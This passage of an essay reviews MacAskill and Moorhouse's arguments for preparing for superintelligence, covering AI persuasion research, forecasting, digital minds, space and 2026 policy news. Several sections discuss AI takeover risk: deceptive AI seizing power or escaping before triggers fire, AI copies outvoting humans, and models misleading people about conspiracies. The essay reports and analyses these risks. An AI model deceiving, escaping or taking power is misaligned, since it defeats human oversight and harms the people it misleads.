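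AI could also make promises binding. Two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, or one country could irrevocably commit itself to retaliate against an attack. Such commitments could end arms races that continue only because neither side trusts the other, but a treaty might also remain in force after both countries came to regret it.

### Persuasion, distrust and forecasting

Large-scale persuasion has always needed skilled people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to give anyone who wants to spread a falsehood the equivalent of an army of the best lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. They call this super-persuasion. They also mention a hopeful result from an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Short dialogues with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months.

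Later research confirms that AI can persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, never added more than one percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Persuasion training made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so controlling access to the biggest models would not keep people from using persuasive AI.

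By 2026 AI was more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared it with world championship debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity. After coaching, the experts could match AI only when it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that its advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly.

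The truth alone does little to protect people from being misled by AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that fact-checking conversations reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans, most of all among the firmest believers. So whether AI informs or misleads people depends largely on its operators' instructions.

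All these participants had agreed to a conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by about one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence of powerful AI persuasion outside studies, although covert campaigns would be hard to detect. A one-point shift could still matter in a close vote if a chatbot with many millions of users moved them all the same way. For now, people's limited willingness to listen to a chatbot argue restrains AI persuasion more than any lack of skill does.

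MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people might instead respond to persuasive machines by distrusting every argument, including good ones. Society might then ignore important discoveries just when research is producing them fastest. The 2026 conspiracy experiment suggests a worse problem than gullibility or blanket distrust, because participants whom the model misled trusted AI more afterwards than those it corrected, and rated the misleading model as more informative. This counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that competition for users will favour honest AI.

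Harmful ideologies could spread for a related reason. False beliefs about witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, and defeating fascism took a war rather than an argument. In the past, badly wrong beliefs often caused practical problems that limited how far people took them. Those problems could shrink if machines provide for people regardless of what they believe, and AI could search for the ideas that spread best.

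On the hopeful side, AI could check claims and arguments as people encounter them, and earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. Expert forecasters still beat the best AI when the paper appeared in early 2025. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won this forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) on a separate Metaculus comparison, using questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

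MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that AI would outperform professional forecasters. It now roughly matches them but does not yet clearly outperform them. They also hope that the trust AI earns by forecasting well will carry over to political and ethical questions. That is less certain, because a dispute about justice can't be settled by checking what happened within a few months, as a forecast can.

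### Digital minds, space and competition

Nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious, and commercial pressures will make the question harder to answer. Companies selling AI companions profit if their products seem to have feelings, while other developers have reason to train AI to deny having any. An AI's statements about itself are therefore poor evidence of whether it is conscious. If some systems can suffer, people could build an industry on their labour before finding out, much as farmers bred chickens to grow four times faster than in the 1950s without regard for the birds' welfare.

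Giving AIs political rights would raise a problem for one person, one vote, which works because people cannot duplicate themselves. In a country with 100 million voters, an AI that made 101 million copies of itself would outvote everyone else, and the copies could then block any attempt to take the vote away. Giving each family of copies one vote would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide when copies had become different enough to count separately.

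Distance and launch costs have so far kept anyone from claiming much of space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to seize the rest of the solar system could make that lead permanent without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from it. They calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could send ten billion one-kilogram probes to other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. They also suspect that settled star systems would be easy to defend, which would let the first arrivals keep them indefinitely, but they know of no thorough study of that question.

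Competition makes several of these dangers worse. If caution slows growth, reckless countries and companies pull ahead, and careful ones lower their standards to keep up. People might also hand over one job after another to AI because it does each better, until they no longer control their governments or economies. Any country that tried to reverse this alone would fall behind. Weapons that one person can use also help blackmailers, since a threat of mass destruction is most believable from someone with little to lose. But AI negotiators could find agreements that humans miss. Two of them could examine both sides' secrets, report only the deal and forget the rest.

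Shared abundance is a challenge because people could waste the chance to achieve it. A century of technological progress at past rates would multiply average incomes about 2.7 times, and robot labour could add far more. Wealthier societies tend to spend more on safety, and rivals have less reason to fight over shares when everyone can become rich. But a few owners of AI and land could take most of the gains, or established interests could block the changes that produce them.

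MacAskill and Moorhouse end their list with challenges nobody has thought of, which may be the majority. Even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the century's main problems. New ideas in ethics or physics could also change how people see the known challenges.

### How remedies conflict

A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project would remove the pressure to cut corners to win a race, but it would also put the most powerful systems in the hands of one small group, the situation where Forethought considers the risk of a coup greatest. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they do centralise. Surveillance could expose a terrorist making a pathogen or officers plotting a coup, but a dictator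 could use the same system to find opponents.

Rights for AI systems could raise or lower the risk of takeover. An AI that can own property, make contracts and refuse work has less reason to deceive people or seize power, because it can pursue its goals openly. The same rights would also let AI systems gain wealth and influence legally, and concern for their welfare might rule out some methods of testing and controlling them. The effect depends partly on the systems' goals. Rights give an AI with modest goals a good alternative to seizing power, but an AI that seeks total control would use them to help it take over.

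## The case for preparing before superintelligence arrives

The conflicts between remedies could be a reason to wait for superintelligence. If people find it hard to weigh the risk of coups against the risk of arms races, a superintelligence would presumably do it better. On the all-or-nothing view, this reason to wait applies to every challenge on the list, because a misaligned superintelligence would make today's work on space law, for example, pointless, and an aligned one could do that work itself.

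The growth figures behind the technology explosion strengthen this case. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort a year after parity equals that of 50 million human researchers. If all of that effort went into one problem, it would do a hundred person-years of thinking in about a minute. An institute that spends years studying the rights of digital minds might therefore save later AI systems very little time.

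MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They agree that searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, because the work only matters in the short period before then. They also see little point in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both will probably come late, though they would like a few people to become experts in each. Their replies focus on cases where more thinking later would not help, because someone has already acted or the chance to reach an agreement has passed.

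### Dangers that come first and chances that expire

People who already run a government or an AI company might be able to seize power without superintelligence, using AI of intermediate ability. They would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since an AI-driven takeover is easier when powerful humans help. That order is plausible but not certain, because human plotters have to hide their plans from colleagues, and AI systems may refuse to take part.

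Good advice can also come too late to carry out. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. If a superintelligence designed a vaccine factory during an outbreak, the design would not be much use until people had built the factory.

Other opportunities close before superintelligence can help. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. The last major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so the next one might still apply during an intelligence explosion. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily make that much faster. Replacing a president or a chief executive can also take years, so voters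 and company boards may already have chosen the people who will decide how to use superintelligence.

Early work can also affect who gets help from superintelligence, when they get it, and how good it is. Officials whose procurement rules forbid advanced AI will get its advice late, even if companies have it early. Developers' choices affect whether AI advisers flatter politicians or question their assumptions. If only a few company leaders have access, outsiders will struggle to hold them to account. Even people who want to defer all other preparation should accept this argument, because their plan depends on superintelligence giving honest advice to people who will listen.

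Putting off a decision until superintelligence can advise on it sometimes requires acting early. For example, an agreement that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the solar system would keep open the question of who owns the stars. Without an agreement, the first country able to launch such probes might decide the question alone.

### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only behind a "veil of ignorance", while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China could each promise now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one country had reached it, that country would have little reason to make this promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that both would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

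Both options give the same expected share, 20%, so a country that valued every unit of power equally would be indifferent. The guarantee is better only if extra power matters less and less. Suppose, for example, that the value of a share is its square root:

value of a guaranteed 20% = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

value of a 20% chance of everything = 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

This country would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 is 0.20. A country that wanted above all to dominate its rival might value each gain in power more than the last. If it valued a share at its square, a guaranteed 20% would be worth only 0.04, and it would prefer the gamble.

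The square-root example also shows why the timing matters. A country with probability p of winning accepts any share above p², and its rival accepts any share above (1 − p)². The amount left to bargain over is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

At even odds, the share left over after each country gets the least it would accept is half of everything. It falls to 32% at odds of 80 to 20, to less than 10% at 95 to 5, and to zero once the winner is known. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each country believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each will insist on more than 56%, and no division satisfies both.

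As evidence that people dislike such gambles, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which assume that people are much more risk-averse about personal wealth than in the square-root example. But governments may not treat power as households treat money, especially if their leaders think a rival's victory would be a disaster. Such leaders might still accept a deal if cooperation left more to divide, for instance by avoiding sabotage or war.

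Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a country with superintelligence could break its promise and the loser might be unable to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult and suggest that AI could help. But AI good enough to guarantee the deal may arrive only when the likely winner is clear and little is left to bargain over. An agreement within one country looks easier, since courts and legislatures already exist. Almost everyone in the US might now support rules to stop a small group from seizing the government, but later the people best placed to seize power would resist those rules.

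### If alignment fails

These replies are of little use if nobody can align superintelligence, as Greg Colbourn objected on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moorhouse compares a person who puts the risk of takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. His comparison assumes equal tractability, meaning that a given effort removes the same fraction of the risk whether the risk is large or small. Work against takeover is then 60 times as valuable to the first person as to the second. If the same effort instead removed the same number of percentage points, the work would be equally valuable to both.

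The comparison also isn't enough for either person to decide what to work on. Suppose the other challenges matter only if takeover is avoided, and then matter as much as takeover. For the person at 60%, work on them is the better choice if it is more than one and a half times as productive as work on preventing takeover. At Colbourn's 90%, it has to be more than nine times as productive.

Colbourn rejects the assumption about tractability. He thinks superintelligence needs at least thirteen nines of reliability (99.99999999999%), while current alignment techniques do not reach three. Another commenter replied that an AI would probably get hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, not trillions, and that developers who caught one attempt could learn how to prevent the next. In Colbourn's version of Moorhouse's wedding comparison, one of the couple is about to join a Mars mission that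 half the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal, so the couple should spend the whole budget on stopping it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a detailed version of his moratorium in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose halting dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks, while keeping today's safe applications available. Governments would have to agree to the halt before superintelligence exists, so supporters of a moratorium also reject deferral, but they disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about what to prepare. Moorhouse doubts that a moratorium is more feasible than commitments that take effect only when a warning sign appears.

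### What people could do now

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in general, because these would help even with unforeseen challenges. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and teach politicians about urgent issues. In March 2026 they published a more specific list, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*. One proposed tool would collect public figures' past claims and predictions and score them against what happened. Another would check compliance with a treaty without revealing either side's secrets.

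Someone also has to decide what values AI should follow, which developers set out in a document called a model specification. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if the US President gives an order that may violate the Constitution, and how sure it must be before refusing. Clear answers could make treaties easier, because a country that knows how a rival's AI will behave can better judge the threat. But the country would need to be able to verify that the AI follows its specification. The first item on the 2026 list is a plan for an independent organisation to test whether models follow their developers' specifications.

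Many civil servants who handle sensitive matters cannot easily use the best AI models. Governments could change their procurement rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with developers and start training staff. These steps are among the most practical proposals and would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

If AI improves in many modest steps, leaders may never agree that an emergency has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues show that whether AI has reached that point depends on how its share of the work is defined. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, well past the trigger, but in August it completed only 26% of research and development work largely unsupervised, about half the trigger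 level. Colbourn worries that by the time anyone confirms the trigger, a dangerous system may already have escaped. Moorhouse agreed that crude triggers could come too late to stop a deceptive AI, but said he mostly had other challenges in mind.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want responsible people to be in charge. Investors, journalists and voters can influence this, and machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed red lines. Researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs, so they would have to organise soon. The 2026 list suggests individual pledges, partly to avoid trouble with competition law. It will be harder for people to agree on which leaders are responsible than to agree that leaders should be.

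Slowing the fastest period of change would give institutions more time. A country with a large lead could pause without losing it, and mandatory safety tests could slow everyone if enough countries adopted them. The most disputed suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. The reasoning is that if developers improve algorithms now, less room for improvement will remain when AI takes over the research, and a shortage of computing power will stop the software feedback loop sooner. Colbourn called this reckless because nobody knows where the threshold for runaway improvement lies. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally made a software explosion happen sooner or become more likely, and called for better measurement. An earlier start would also leave less time for every other preparation.

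MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly recommend research into which rights would be desirable for digital minds. Some possible rights have no human equivalent. For example, anyone with a saved copy of a digital person could restart it, so a right to leave bad conditions might have to include a ban on reloading copies that objected. For space, they suggest restrictions that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The 2026 list adds a possible moratorium on interstellar travel until a date such as 2100. However, Forethought is much less confident about space than about its other projects, because space may become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion.

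### What had changed by December 2026

In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's plan for an international convention to govern the intelligence explosion, which builds on the idea of a trigger point. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the explosion had begun. The US would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month at that point and hosting negotiations on new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and AI itself. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

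MacAskill concedes that this is a "buck-passing" solution, and that the main alternative is to negotiate the rules as soon as possible. He prefers to wait for better AI advice and clearer evidence of what is coming. His plan would therefore settle early when to hold a convention, but leave the decisions until then. It would work only if change was fast enough to need a convention but slow enough to hold one, and if the US was more than a month ahead. The US might also ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence. One of MacAskill's answers is to require further development to happen within an international collaboration, which would make it harder for one country to win alone. He published the plan as unfinished work from a line of research he did not expect to continue.

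Diplomats have made slower progress on autonomous weapons, which they had been discussing for more than a decade when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Countries can still shape these norms, but starting early does not overcome opposition from the states that make the most weapons.

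The opportunity in space law now looks less certain than it did in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements by around 2027, based mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials. They also cited UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs*, in which the UN's space office argues for a conference in 2027, when work on space resources, lunar activities and sustainability would converge. But Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that in June 2026 the UN's space committee failed to reach consensus on holding the conference in 2027. Even with a large Austrian contribution, the organisers would be short of money. The committee also could not agree on its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027.

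The US government has relied on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These auditors could provide the measurements needed for a trigger point, but only if their remit covers the automation of research.

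The US and China have started to talk, but they are far from agreeing to share power. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the dialogue would include a channel for AI incidents. After Trump met President Xi in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

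### Preparation as insurance

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but they argue for preparing even though it might never happen. It is too late to buy home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. They say much of the preparation would be enormously valuable if needed and would waste little if not. Their example is a commitment to take precautions only if tests show that AI has a dangerous new ability. Until then, the commitment requires only designing and running the tests.

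Some of these preparations could make matters worse, unlike home insurance, which does not make a fire more likely. Starting the explosion early could bring on the danger it is meant to reduce, and some rights for digital minds could make a takeover easier. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow automated AI research, but warn that a government could abuse this power to hold back every company except one it favours. They also list delayed benefits, such as new medical treatments, as a drawback of slowing research. Even harmless preparation takes skilled people away from other work. This matters most to those who, like Colbourn, think takeover is likely.

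The insurance argument therefore works well for research, staff training and better measurement, which are fairly cheap and easy to stop. It works less well for treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse value early space law partly because it could last for decades, but a badly designed treaty could last just as long. The temporary rules they suggest would limit the damage, though a rule that expires on a fixed date might lapse just before anyone needs it.
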